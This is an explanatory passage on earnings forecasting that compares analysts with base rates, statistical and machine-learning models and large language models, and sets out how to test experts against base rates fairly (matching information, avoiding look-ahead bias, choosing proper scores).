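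Older studies sometimes disagree because their methods can't distinguish copying from reacting to the same news. According to Naujoks and colleagues, a study of British forecasts from 1986 to 1997 found strong herding, while a study of German forecasts from 1988 to 1993 found none.

*Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, a newer paper, tests directly whether analysts have an incentive to match one another. In theory, if forecasters want to match one another, their forecasts move closer together as more people join, and if they want to differ, the forecasts spread out. When two brokerages merge, they often drop one of the analysts who followed the same company, which changes the number of forecasters for reasons unrelated to that company. The paper uses these mergers and finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd.

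Pressure to conform doesn't contradict the exaggeration results, since an analyst can feel it and still go too far. Suppose an analyst's research deserves a weight of 40%, but the analyst thinks it deserves 60% and cautiously settles on 50%. The analyst is herding relative to their own belief, but the published forecast still gives the research too much weight. The test by Bernhardt and colleagues detects only the final result.

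Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that professional forecasters of the economy reacted too much to their own information and too little to information that everyone had. Forecasts made without strategic incentives didn't show this bias, so the professionals were probably trying to look different from one another rather than copying.

### How wide should the range be?

The 15 forecasts for 3M's sales growth spanned 5.6 percentage points, while the middle half of its reference class spanned 15.3. This gap can't show that the analysts copied each other, because growth varies between firms for reasons that every analyst of 3M could see.

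A fairer benchmark for herding would be the spread of analysts' forecasts for similar companies at the same horizon. If those forecasts usually differ by about 5 points, the agreement on 3M is ordinary. If they usually differ by 15, the agreement is worth investigating, and the test by Bernhardt and colleagues could show whether the 3M forecasts were too close together.

Du and Budescu (2018), in *How (Over) Confident Are Financial Analysts?*, took more than 200,000 forecasts of American companies' earnings for the 2014 financial year and turned them into ranges, each from the lowest forecast to the highest. Theising and colleagues report that the hit rate, the share of results inside the range, was between 37% and 52%, depending on the horizon.

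The hit rate depends heavily on how the researcher builds the range. According to Fujiyama's (2018) summary of the study for the CFA Institute, it was about 45% when Du and Budescu grouped forecasts into 100-day periods and about 35% with 50-day periods. Shorter periods contain fewer forecasts, so the ranges are narrower. The hit rate rose to about 70% when they used all the forecasts for a company, and was about 40% when they used only one analyst's successive forecasts for it.

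Whether such hit rates are low depends on how many forecasts the range contains. Suppose a company's result were one more draw from the same distribution as its forecasts. With 15 forecasts, it would be equally likely to land in any of the 16 gaps below, between and above them. Fourteen of those gaps are inside the range, so the hit rate would be 14/16, or 87.5%. With two forecasts it would be 1/3. A hit rate of 40% is therefore poor for a range containing 15 forecasts, but quite good for one containing two.

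Du and Budescu's data contain roughly 35 to 40 forecasts per company. For that many forecasts, this calculation gives about 95%, but the actual rate was 70%. Some companies have far fewer forecasts, which lowers the expected rate, but probably not to 70%. The shortfall doesn't by itself prove that the analysts were overconfident, because each had published a single best estimate, not a range, and results should vary more than best estimates.

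As with managers' forecasts, past errors give a more realistic range, in this case the errors of consensus forecasts for similar companies. Suppose that in 80% of those cases the result was between 6 points below the consensus and 5 points above it. The middle of the analysts' range for 3M was about 0.5%, so an 80% range for its growth would be −5.5% to 5.5%, about twice as wide as theirs.

### What averaging can and can't do

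Because averaging can't remove the errors that analysts share, adding more analysts to a consensus soon stops helping.

Suppose each analyst's noise has a standard deviation of 4 cents, or a variance of 16, and half of that variance is shared, for example because everyone relied on the same faulty industry report. Averaging 16 analysts leaves a variance of 8 + 8/16 = 8.5, or a standard deviation of 2.9 cents, compared with 1 cent if all the noise were independent. Averaging 100 analysts would only reduce the 2.9 cents to 2.8. Herding adds to the shared part, because an analyst who copies a forecast also copies its mistakes.

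Even honest forecasts can make the consensus less accurate than it could be. Suppose the first analyst's research points to $1.10 and the second's, which is equally reliable, points to $1.00. The first publishes $1.10. The second takes that into account and publishes $1.05, the best estimate from all the research. The average of the two published figures is $1.075, which counts the first analyst's research three times as heavily as the second's. If the second analyst had ignored the first and published $1.00, the average would have been $1.05. Exaggerating the difference from earlier forecasts can therefore improve the consensus, even though it makes individual forecasts less accurate.

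*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* tested this on Estimize, a website where investment professionals, students and others forecast company earnings. The researchers randomly prevented some users from seeing others' forecasts before making their own. The consensus was more accurate when users forecast independently.

Professional analysts can't avoid seeing each other's forecasts, but whoever calculates the consensus can adjust for this. LSEG's SmartEstimate gives more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts with better records, and leaves out old forecasts, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*. In the example, a consensus that used only the latest forecast would be $1.05, because that forecast already includes what the first analyst knew.

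## Who is more accurate, the analyst or the statistical forecast?

Analysts usually forecast earnings for the next quarter or year more accurately than statistical models do, but the models are usually more accurate two or more years ahead. Models that use analysts' forecasts as one of their inputs tend to be the most accurate.

### From one company's history to everyone's

The first statistical forecasts to be compared with analysts' came from time-series models, which forecast a company's earnings from its own past earnings. The simplest is the random walk, which forecasts that next year's earnings will equal this year's. In 1978 Lawrence Brown and Michael Rozeff found that analysts were more accurate than time-series models, and Dov Fried and Dan Givoly reached the same conclusion in 1982. Analysts had the advantage of knowing things that past earnings don't show, such as a new contract,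 and of often forecasting later, after some of the year's quarterly results were out.

In a 2001 survey of the field, S. P. Kothari wrote that research on time-series models of earnings was dying out because analysts' forecasts were a better substitute and easy to obtain.

Bradshaw, Drake, Myers and Myers found in 2012 that the random walk was more accurate than analysts at longer horizons, for small, young or thinly covered companies, and when analysts forecast a fall or a large change in earnings. For earnings two and three years ahead, carrying the analysts' one-year forecast forward gave the best estimate.

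Most companies have too short a history to fit a time-series model reliably. Hou, van Dijk and Zhang (2012) avoided this problem by fitting a single regression to thousands of past cases from many companies, relating future earnings to figures such as current earnings, assets and dividends. Such a model can produce a forecast for a company that listed last year or that no analyst follows. In 2013 Eric So built a similar regression from a few accounting ratios and used it to predict analysts' errors.

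### How a model builds its own reference class

A reference class gives every company in it the same forecast, the average outcome of the past cases. A pooled regression lets the forecast vary with each company's figures. Suppose the past cases give this rule:

next year's earnings per share = $0.20 + 0.8 × this year's earnings per share

Under a straight-line rule, a company that earned $1.00 gets a forecast of $1.00, and one that earned $3.00 gets $2.60. The rule doesn't sort companies into classes, and like shrinkage, it moves forecasts for unusual companies toward the average. But it assumes that the same line fits every company. If loss-making companies tend to recover quickly while very profitable ones fade slowly, one line will fit both badly.

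A decision tree does not make that assumption. The computer tries many ways of dividing the past cases in two, such as companies with a loss and companies with a profit, or those with sales above and below $500 million. It keeps the division that gives the smallest total squared error when each group's average is the forecast for its cases. It then divides each group again in the same way. The final groups are reference classes, and a new company's forecast is the average outcome of the group it falls into.

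A tree uses companies' outcomes to determine which ones count as similar, whereas industry codes and size classes ignore outcomes. In the imaginary market of water utilities and start-ups, a tree would separate the two almost at once because their growth rates are so different. It would group firms by the last digit of their phone numbers only by luck.

A tree that keeps dividing will end with one past case in each group, and its forecasts will reflect chance. A random forest reduces this problem by growing hundreds of trees, each on a different random sample of cases and variables, and averaging their forecasts. A past case that shares a group with our company in 300 of 500 trees then counts far more than one that does so in five. This is much like keeping a large reference class and giving the most similar cases more weight. Gradient boosting instead starts with one small tree, fits a second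 to the errors of the first, and continues in that way.

Statistical methods can also estimate a whole distribution, as a reference class does. *You have a point, but a point is not enough* uses machine learning to estimate the distribution of a company's earnings just before the announcement.

### Analysts against machines at three horizons

*Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021) compared analysts' forecasts with those of statistical models for American non-financial companies that reported annual earnings between 1990 and 2020. The analysts' forecast was the median of those made within 45 days of the company's annual results, so that analysts and models started from the same accounts. The models used share-price data and the latest three years of accounting figures, and the researchers fitted them on rolling five-year windows. They tried seven machine-learning methods, of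 which five were forms of regression that penalise large coefficients and two were based on decision trees.

The score is the mean squared error divided by the average squared earnings per share. Perfect forecasts would score 0%, and a forecast of zero earnings for every company would score 100%.

| Forecast | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 11.0% | 36.7% | 42.4% |
| Random walk | 20.1% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
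| So's regression | 21.9% | 31.7% | 30.7% |
| Best machine-learning model | 15.6% | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| Best model that also uses analysts' forecasts | 9.7% | 24.2% | 24.3% |

One year ahead, the analysts' error was about 30% smaller than the best model's. Two years ahead, their error was 40% larger, and a forecast of no change in earnings would have been slightly more accurate than theirs.

Picking the best of seven statistical methods after seeing the results makes the statistical forecast look slightly more accurate, but it doesn't change which forecast was better, because all seven methods were worse than the analysts at one year and better at two and three. The three-year results need more caution. They cover 10,831 company-years, compared with 47,542 at one year, because analysts mostly publish three-year forecasts for larger, older and more profitable companies. The rise in the analysts'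 error from 36.7% to 42.4% therefore partly reflects a different set of companies.

Combining analysts' forecasts with a statistical model reduced the error at every horizon. The best combination improved on the analysts alone most at long horizons, reducing the error by 13% at one year, 34% at two and 43% at three. It improved on the best model alone most at short horizons, reducing the error by 38%, 8% and 3% over the same years.

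### Bias plus noise minus information

De Silva and Thesmar explain the pattern by dividing the gap between analyst and machine into three parts. They begin by writing a company's actual earnings as a sum:

earnings = x + z + e

Here x is the best possible forecast from the public data that the model uses, z is what the analyst knows beyond those data, and e is the surprise that nobody could foresee. The analyst's forecast is also a sum:

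analyst's forecast = g + z + n

The analyst's reading of the public data is g, which may differ from x, and n is noise. An ideal model forecasts x, so its error is z + e. The analyst's error is (x − g) + e − n, because z appears in both the forecast and the result and cancels out. The parts are unrelated to one another, so when we square the errors and take averages, the cross terms disappear:

- machine's mean squared error = variance of z + variance of e
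- analyst's mean squared error = average of (x − g)² + variance of e + variance of n

Subtracting the first from the second removes the surprise, which affects both equally:

analyst's error − machine's error = bias + noise − information

Bias is the average of (x − g)², noise is the variance of n, and information is the variance of z. For example, suppose the standard deviation is 5 cents a share for the analyst's private knowledge, 10 cents for surprises and 2 cents for noise, and the analyst typically misreads the public data by 3 cents. The machine's squared error is 25 + 100 = 125, and the analyst's is 9 + 100 + 4 = 113. The gap is 9 + 4 − 25 = −12. The analyst is more accurate because private knowledge reduces squared error by 25, while misreading the data and noise add only 13.

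Nobody observes x, g, z or n, so the researchers estimated their sizes. They trained the same methods twice, once to predict earnings and once to predict the analysts' forecasts. The difference between the two predictions for a company is the bias, or how analysts typically misread companies like it. The researchers then subtracted each prediction from the actual figure. The unexplained part of the forecast that moves with the unexplained part of earnings is information, and the rest is noise.

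The table gives the average estimates from the 2021 working paper across the seven methods, on roughly the same scale as before.

| | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2.39% | 11.36% | 12.59% |
| Noise | 1.58% | 5.19% | 8.65% |
| Information | 5.68% | 4.63% | 5.62% |
| Bias + noise − information | −1.71% | 11.92% | 15.62% |

The last row only roughly matches the gap between analysts and machines in the previous table (−4.6, 10.5 and 17.3 points), because the researchers divided by the share price and trimmed extreme cases before estimating the three parts.

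### Does the analysts' extra knowledge last?

In the working paper, the analysts' information advantage is about as large at three years as at one. The journal version, de Silva and Thesmar (2024), concludes instead that the advantage "decays rapidly" as the horizon lengthens, while bias and noise still grow strongly. The later result is more plausible, since knowing that a factory has a full order book for the spring helps a lot in forecasting this year's earnings but little in forecasting earnings three years away.

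The working paper's own figures also fit the later result better. If analysts have information I and noise N, adding their forecasts to a model should reduce its squared error by I² / (I + N). The 2021 estimates imply reductions of 4.4 points at one year, 2.2 at two and 2.2 at three. The best combinations actually reduced it by 6.0, 2.0 and 0.7 points, so the three-year reduction was only about a third of the implied one. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures use slightly different scales, but a fading advantage would produce a shortfall like this.

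The working paper's estimate may be flat because it assumes that analysts use their private knowledge correctly. If they exaggerate it, the method overstates how much they know and also counts some of the exaggeration as noise. Chen and Jiang found such exaggeration even in quarterly forecasts. When de Silva and Thesmar allowed for exaggeration in an appendix, they found it at long horizons but not at short ones, and the information advantage sloped slightly downward.

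The revision changes the explanation for the gap between analysts and machines more than it changes which is more accurate. The gap itself is measured, so if information is smaller at three years, bias and noise together must be smaller too. If information were 1 point instead of 5.6, for example, bias and noise would have to total about 16.6 points instead of 21.2 to produce the same gap, and they would still be far larger than information.

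It is puzzling that bias and noise grow with the forecast horizon, because a sensible forecaster who knows little about a distant year should use the long-run average, which would make the forecast uninformative but neither noisy nor biased. De Silva and Thesmar propose that analysts instead use a rough personal guess tied to current earnings, and rely on it more when the outcome is harder to predict. Their model fits the estimates well and correctly implies that analysts disagree more at longer horizons and that noise is greater for companies with volatile earnings.

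Adding more analysts would remove only part of the noise. In the 2021 estimates, going from one analyst to a very large number would reduce it from 1.8% to 0.4% in one-year forecasts, but only from 6.5% to 3.2% in three-year forecasts, so about half of the three-year noise is shared among analysts.

The 2024 version also shows that noise that grows with the forecast horizon can by itself reverse the relationship between analysts' revisions and their later errors, even if analysts neither overreact nor underreact. This is another reason to be cautious about Bordalo and colleagues' revision test as evidence on overreaction.

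### Does the machine need the analyst?

van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, used a random forest to forecast earnings from one quarter to two years ahead. Despite the title, the machine's inputs include the analysts' forecasts, along with company accounts and figures for the whole economy. The analysts' forecasts turned out to be among its most important predictors, so the contest is really between analysts alone and analysts with a machine's help.

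The researchers measure analysts' bias as the difference between the analysts' forecast and the machine's, which investors could calculate before the result is known. On average analysts were too optimistic, and more so at longer horizons. Shares of companies whose analyst forecasts most exceeded the machine's earned lower returns afterwards, which suggests that the measured optimism was real and that investors had believed the forecasts.

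Managers also seem to have noticed, since companies issued more shares when forecasts were too high by this measure, sometimes up to two years before the earnings being forecast. Richardson and colleagues had linked share sales to the end of the walk-down, when a company has just beaten a low forecast. The two accounts differ mainly in when the shares are sold, so both could be right for different companies.

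Van Binsbergen and colleagues also tested linear models such as So's and found them less accurate than analysts. One problem is that actual earnings follow a curve rather than a straight line when plotted against analysts' forecasts. Another is that researchers often choose a linear model's variables because earlier work found that they predict earnings, so the model benefits from knowledge that nobody had at the time of the forecast. So's forecasts had seemed to predict share returns, but most of that ability disappeared after the 2000s.

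Campbell, Ham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expectations Matter* that whether machine learning beats analysts depends heavily on how the researcher builds the model. They fitted 3,024 versions, covering the choices that earlier papers had made, and 80% failed to beat the analysts. Their best version was consistently more accurate than analysts, but they dispute that machine learning is better in general and find that the winning margin is often small.

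An earlier version of the paper, in Ham (2024), *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*, reports a failure rate of nearly 90% and describes the tests in detail. The tests cover forecasts made from 1990 to 2020 by six types of model, from ordinary regression to gradient boosting. The measure is the average reduction in absolute error for a share priced at $10. The table shows the best version of each type, with quarterly errors multiplied by four to put them on a yearly scale. The "two-year" forecasts were made 12 to 23 months before the announcement.

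| How the model uses analysts' forecasts | Types that beat analysts, next quarter | Types that beat analysts, two-year | Best margin, next quarter | Best margin, two-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't use them | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | none | 2.1 cents |
| As one input among many | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.9 cents | 5.4 cents |
| It predicts the analysts' errors | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1.9 cents | 6.0 cents |

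Even ordinary regression was more accurate than the analysts when it was used to correct their forecasts. Correcting forecasts is easier than making them from scratch because the model has to learn only the analysts' usual errors, not everything they already know. According to the published version, the most useful predictors were the analysts' earlier errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the share price.

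The two papers conflict most directly in the second row. Van Binsbergen and colleagues fed analysts' forecasts into a random forest and found it more accurate than the analysts. In Ham's tests, a random forest with the same kind of input was less accurate than the analysts at both horizons. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Van Binsbergen and colleagues compared squared errors, which favour forecasts of the mean, while Ham compared absolute errors, which favour forecasts of the median.

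In Ham's tests, the choice of which errors to minimize in training mattered more than any other. Models that minimized absolute errors were more accurate than those that minimized squared errors, by an average of 6.3% of the share price. A typical company's yearly earnings are only about 6% of its share price, so some of the models that minimized squared errors must have been very inaccurate, presumably because a few extreme companies distorted them. Ham reports that the same choices also came out best when the test used squared errors, which suggests that the advantage didn't come only from training and testing on the same measure.

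The 80% figure counts every combination of choices equally, including ones that a careful forecaster would discard after one trial, so it can mislead if you take it as the chance that a given machine forecast is bad. The winning margin can make machine forecasts look better than they are, because the researchers picked the best of 3,024 versions on the same record that they used to measure it. However, luck probably explains little of the margin, because the best versions in each of the three decades shared the same main features. They used gradient boosting, minimized absolute errors, predicted the analysts' errors and kept the data in time order when choosing their settings.

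### Where the margin is large

The statistical model's advantage depends most on the size of the company. For the largest fifth of companies, which make up 87% of the market's value, the best model reduced the error by only 0.6 cents on a $10 share for both next-quarter and two-year forecasts. For the smallest fifth, it reduced the error by 5.7 cents for the next quarter and 17.1 cents for two years. Zhongjin Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?* that this is because twenty analysts who follow Starbucks can check their work against one another's, while the only analyst of a small company has nobody to learn from.

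The margin also grew with distance from the announcement, from 0.9 cents one month before to 2.7 cents three months before and 6.7 cents nineteen months before. This agrees with de Silva and Thesmar's result that analysts become less accurate relative to statistical forecasts as the horizon lengthens.

The models' margin over analysts has shrunk over the years, but between 2010 and 2020 the best model still beat them by about 1 cent for the next quarter and 3.3 cents for the two-year forecasts. Analysts also improved relative to the random walk, a method that can't have changed, so they have become better forecasters or earnings have become harder to extrapolate. Ham suspects that analysts now use machine learning themselves but has only circumstantial evidence.

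Models did noticeably worse relative to analysts around the end of recessions. Analysts can see a recovery coming, but a model fitted to the past several years mostly reflects conditions that are about to change. Adding economic indicators to the model didn't help.

Investors seem to know about analysts' predictable errors. Campbell and colleagues examined how share prices moved when companies announced earnings. A result that matches what investors expected shouldn't move the price, so the size of the movement shows whether they expected the analysts' figure or the machine's. Prices followed the best machine forecast more closely than the analysts' forecast. Investors corrected most of the analysts' bias at first, but took up to nine months to correct the rest.

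Analysts' forecasts can be partly corrected using only the forecasts themselves. In I/B/E/S data for 1985 to 2018, a regression on the consensus forecasts for the current quarter, the rest of the year and the following year explained 10.5% of the variation in errors for the current year, almost as much as the 10.7% explained by a long list of company characteristics. The regression gave more weight to the forecast for the current quarter and less to the forecast for the following year, as one would expect if analysts take more care over figures that investors will soon check.

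### Can a language model forecast earnings?

The models discussed so far learn from tables of past cases with known outcomes. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text, and a user can ask it for a forecast without further training. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 standardized financial statements with the company names removed and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 was right 60.4% of the time, about 7 percentage points more often than analysts, as Quartz reported. It was about as accurate as a machine-learning model trained for the task.

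Checking only whether a forecaster got the direction of earnings right leaves out the size of the change, which investors need to know. A forecast of "up" counts as correct whether profits rise by one cent or double. A fair test also needs a simple baseline. If earnings rise at 55% of companies, a forecaster who always says "up" will be right 55% of the time.

The more serious objection is that the model's training text may have contained the outcomes. GPT-4 was trained on news about companies' results up to a cutoff date, so it could be recalling 2015 earnings rather than forecasting them. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a paper on filtering out such contaminated signals, Lopez-Lira and colleagues proved that if a model has memorized the outcomes, you can't tell from its accuracy on them whether it can forecast. A model that is right for 60% of companies in 2015 might be a moderately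 good forecaster. It might also have no skill, recall the right answer for a fifth of the companies and guess the rest, getting half of those right (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6).

Kim and colleagues removed the names to keep the model from relying on memory, and they argue in a policy brief based on their paper that memory doesn't explain their result. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) expresses less confidence in such precautions. Masking removes some of the cues that lead a model to a memorized fact but leaves subtler ones, and the figures in a set of accounts can be as distinctive as a name. Testing only on outcomes after the model's cutoff date is the sure way to avoid the problem, but that period is short for popular models, which limits how much such a test can prove.

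Li, Tu and Zhou (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, tested GPT-4 on earnings press releases from around its cutoff date. Its earnings forecasts were significantly less accurate than the analysts', which the researchers traced to how it processed both the text and the numbers.

This doesn't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, because the tasks differed. They gave GPT-4 standardized statements and asked only for the direction of earnings, while Li and colleagues gave it press releases and judged the accuracy of its earnings forecasts. A model could do well at the first task and badly at the second. If memorized outcomes had helped GPT-4 in the first study, we would also expect it to do worse near its cutoff date, where its training data contained fewer outcomes, but its weaker performance there doesn't prove that they helped.

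A fixed training cutoff can also be useful. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) treat each frozen version of a model as a record of public text up to its cutoff. They found that information extracted from these versions was associated with companies' later results and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures showed. Language models therefore seem to contain some predictive information that doesn't come from having seen the outcomes in training. However, the comparison was with valuation measures, and analysts may have the same information.

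In the largest of these tests, *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models forecast American companies' earnings per share for the next quarter. The models had the management discussion from each company's quarterly report, the company's financial rankings and the analysts' consensus. The full set of 45,964 reports ran from 2001 to 2024. The models' forecasts were slightly cautious, falling on average at the 43rd percentile of the analysts' forecasts. The models did not consistently forecast more accurately than individual analysts, even though their training text covered much of the period and any memory of the results should have helped them.

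Wang and colleagues then asked the models to adjust the consensus instead of making their own forecasts. This raised the share of forecasts within the range of the analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but made the forecasts less accurate. The consensus always lies within that range, so in the other 40% of cases the models adjusted it enough to put the forecast above or below every analyst's.

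Correcting the analysts worked best in the tests by Campbell and colleagues but backfired in those by Wang and colleagues. This is probably because the earlier models learned from thousands of past analyst errors how large a correction usually improves a forecast, while the language models had to judge each adjustment from the report in front of them, which is an inside view. Fine-tuning a language model on the analysts' record might remove this handicap, but Wang and colleagues tested the models without such training. The 13 models are also fairly small, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

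Analysts have begun to use generative AI in their own work, so it is becoming harder to compare them with statistical forecasts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that the accuracy of analysts' forecasts declined after they adopted it. To test whether conflicting signals and limited attention explain the decline, the paper compares analysts who follow many companies, work in small teams or revise several forecasts on the same day with those who don't. It also compares the analysts with a random forest trained on the information available to them, to separate the effect of AI on the analysts from any change in how hard the companies were to forecast.

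## What makes a test of experts against base rates fair?

In a fair test, one side wins because its forecasts are better, not because it had better data, easier companies or a score that suits it. Researchers can unintentionally tilt a comparison towards either the experts or the statistics. The steps below are in the order a tester should take them. Testers have to make most of the choices before anyone looks at the results, because it is hard to choose impartially once they know which side is winning.

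### Decide what counts as the result

Suppose a company earns $2.00 a share from its ordinary business but takes a one-off charge of 50 cents for closing a factory, so its accounts show $1.50. An analyst had forecast $2.05, leaving out one-off items as analysts usually do. A model trained on past net income had forecast $1.60. If the actual result is taken to be $1.50, the analyst missed by 55 cents and the model by 10. If it is taken to be $2.00, the analyst missed by 5 cents and the model by 40.

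The tester should choose one definition of earnings, fit the model to it and score both the model and the analysts against it. De Silva and Thesmar used the earnings that I/B/E/S records, which follow the analysts' definition. An investor who cares about factory closures may prefer reported earnings, which include the charges for them. The tester should then first lower the analysts' forecasts by the usual gap between the two measures, estimated from earlier years, because the analysts weren't trying to predict those charges.

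Share splits can also spoil the comparison. If a company splits each share into two after the forecast, a perfect forecast of $2.00 in earnings per share will look like double the actual result unless the tester halves it. Takeovers are the problem for sales forecasts, because they raise the growth rates in a reference class but analysts rarely forecast them before they are announced.

### Give both sides the same information

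Every forecast needs a date so that the tester can see whether one side had newer information. A model that uses the annual results is better informed than a consensus that still contains forecasts made before them. The analysts have the advantage if they forecast in October and the model uses nothing after the accounts published in February. The tester should remove any advantage that comes from timing, but not an analyst's private knowledge, which is part of what an expert contributes.

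De Silva and Thesmar's 45-day limit on analysts' forecasts leaves analysts with a small information advantage over the model, since an analyst who publishes on day 40 has 40 days of news that the model lacks. The researchers therefore counted only each analyst's earliest forecast in the period, and they found that a 30-day limit gave similar results.

The model should also use company accounts as first published. Suppose a company announces earnings of $1.20 a share in February and corrects the figure to $0.90 in November after finding an accounting error. If the database keeps only the corrected figure, a forecast dated February will use information that nobody had until November. The tester should normally score forecasts against the first published figure too, since that is what analysts were trying to predict.

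Look-ahead bias of this kind can produce convincing results. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' random forest, described in the previous section, seemed to identify shares whose analysts were too optimistic. Trading against the model's predicted errors earned 1.54% a month more than the shares' risk would explain, or about 20% a year. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attribute that result to look-ahead bias. When they removed the bias, the extra return disappeared, and ordinary linear models forecast earnings just as accurately. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had posted a corrigendum to their study in January 2025. The share-return result therefore no longer supports the claim that the model measured real optimism.

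The original return had a t-statistic of 5.84, meaning that it was nearly six standard errors from zero. Chance would almost never produce a t-statistic that large, but a significance test can't detect whether the model used information it should not have had.

Choosing variables with hindsight has the same effect, as already noted for linear models. *Real Time ML* (2024) gives an example from share returns. Researchers reported in the mid-2000s that growth in a company's assets helps to predict its share returns, so a model that uses asset growth to "predict" returns in 1985 relies on a discovery investors of the time were unlikely to have made. To avoid this, de Silva and Thesmar gave their models ordinary items from company accounts instead of the ratios that earlier papers had found useful.

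Language models are the hardest forecasters to test fairly, because only the short period after their training cutoff is safe to use. One test in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* had 60 quarters of data from the model's training period and only three from after it.

### Settle the rules before seeing the outcomes

The tester should write down the reference class, the variables that define it, the number of past years, the horizon and the scoring rule before calculating any result. Otherwise the tester can keep trying different choices until one side wins. If 20 independent useless methods each have a 5% chance of seeming to beat the analysts, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

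Testers working with historical data can't fully forget what happened, so they usually make their choices using the earlier years and score the method once on the later ones. A tester who tries several reference classes should report all of them.

A fair test chooses its experts without using their results from the test years. Suppose 1,000 analysts have no advantage over the base-rate model, so that each has a 50% chance of beating it in any year. About one of them will beat it ten years in a row by luck (0.5¹⁰ is 1 in 1,024). A tester who picks the analysts with the best records and compares them with the model over those same years would mistake that luck for skill.

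### Keep every company, and score both sides on the same ones

Between a quarter and just over a third of American firms disappear within five years, depending on the sample, so many five-year forecasts have no result to check them against. Dropping these companies usually helps the side that was too optimistic, because the failures would have been its largest errors.

The tester needs a rule for each way a company can disappear from the sample. A bankrupt company has clearly missed a growth target, but an acquired company might have gone on to meet it. For takeovers, the tester can score the forecast on the years before the deal, or check whether the missing cases could change the result. Suppose a model beats the analysts on 45 of 80 surviving companies and loses on 35, while another 20 companies have disappeared. If the analysts would have won on all 20, they would lead by 55 to 45, so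 the survivors alone aren't enough to decide which forecasts are better.

Analysts also choose which companies to follow, which can make their forecasts look better than they are. Suppose a model forecasts 100 companies with a mean squared error of 20, and analysts forecast only the 50 with the steadiest results, with an error of 12. If the model's error on those 50 companies is 8, it was more accurate than the analysts, and its overall error was higher only because it also forecast the harder cases. A fair test compares the two only where both made a forecast, and reports the model's results for the other companies separately.

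Researchers often delete extreme cases as likely data errors, which is reasonable if the rule treats analysts and base rates alike. A rule that deletes the cases with the largest analyst errors removes the analysts' worst forecasts along with the typing mistakes. De Silva and Thesmar used such a rule to delete a very small number of cases, and they acknowledge that it was their only filter that relied on later information. Any effect on the results would have favoured the analysts.

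### Choose a score that matches the forecast

Squared error rewards forecasting the mean and absolute error the median, which can be far apart in skewed data. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly a mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can mislead. It simulates 100,000 daily values of an asset, most of them small and a few very large, and compares three forecasters. One knows exactly how the values arise and always forecasts the true mean for the day. The other two each forecast one fixed number every day.

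| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who knows the true mean | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Always forecasts 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Always forecasts 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 |

A constant forecast close to zero had a slightly lower absolute error than the expert's forecast, but only because the expert forecast the mean, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. When Gneiting had the expert forecast the median, which was less than half the mean, the expert's absolute error fell to 0.86, the lowest of all.

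Absolute percentage error, the size of the miss divided by the outcome, distorted the comparison much more. By that score, the constant forecast of 0.05 did about 18 times as well as the expert. The score favours low forecasts because a forecast that is too high can miss by any percentage, while one that is too low can miss by at most 100%. If earnings are equally likely to be $1 or $4 a share, a forecast of $1 has an expected percentage error of 37.5%, and a forecast of $2.50, the true average, has one of about 94%. Even so, in three surveys of businesses that Gneiting cites, from 1995 to 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used this score.

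Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how you will score them, or asking them for a specific figure such as the mean. Neither is possible with forecasts that analysts published years ago. A tester can instead report both squared and absolute errors, with a version of the model fitted to each. If the winner changes with the score, the test is inconclusive.

A test for bias can't replace a test of accuracy. Many good models use regularization, which pulls forecasts toward the average to avoid following chance patterns in the data. This adds a little bias but removes a lot of noise. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) shows that even rational forecasters who regularize optimally fail the standard tests for efficient use of information. So analysts who fail such a test may still be more accurate than base rates.

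### Put companies on one scale

An error of 10 cents is small for a company that earns $8 a share and large for one that earns 20 cents, so researchers often divide the error by the share price. The price should come from before the forecast, since a later one may already reflect the result. Very low-priced shares can dominate the average, because a 20-cent error is 20% of a $1 share but only 0.4% of a $50 share. A tester can limit this effect by leaving out shares below a price fixed in advance, or by reporting results separately by company size.

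Dividing the forecast error by the company's actual earnings gives misleading percentages when those earnings are near zero. A forecast of 5 cents is 400% too high if the company earns one cent. If the company loses one cent, the error on the same forecast is −600%, so an optimistic forecast looks like a pessimistic one.

De Silva and Thesmar's score avoids the problem because it divides by squared earnings averaged over all of a year's companies. Expert and base-rate forecasts have the same denominator, so the scaling can't change which scores better within a year. For an investor who chooses how many shares of each company to hold, the score is also the fraction of the possible benefit lost by relying on the forecast instead of knowing the result. This assumes that companies' earnings are equally volatile and unrelated to one another.

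Loss-making companies need a measure other than percentage growth, such as the change in earnings divided by share price or total assets. Losses tend not to last as long as profits, so a random walk forecast, which assumes no change in earnings, does badly for companies that have just made a loss. Leaving these companies out of a test can make the random walk look more accurate than it is.

### Score ranges and whole distributions

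A reference class gives a distribution of possible results, so the tester also needs a way to score distributions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that such a score should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

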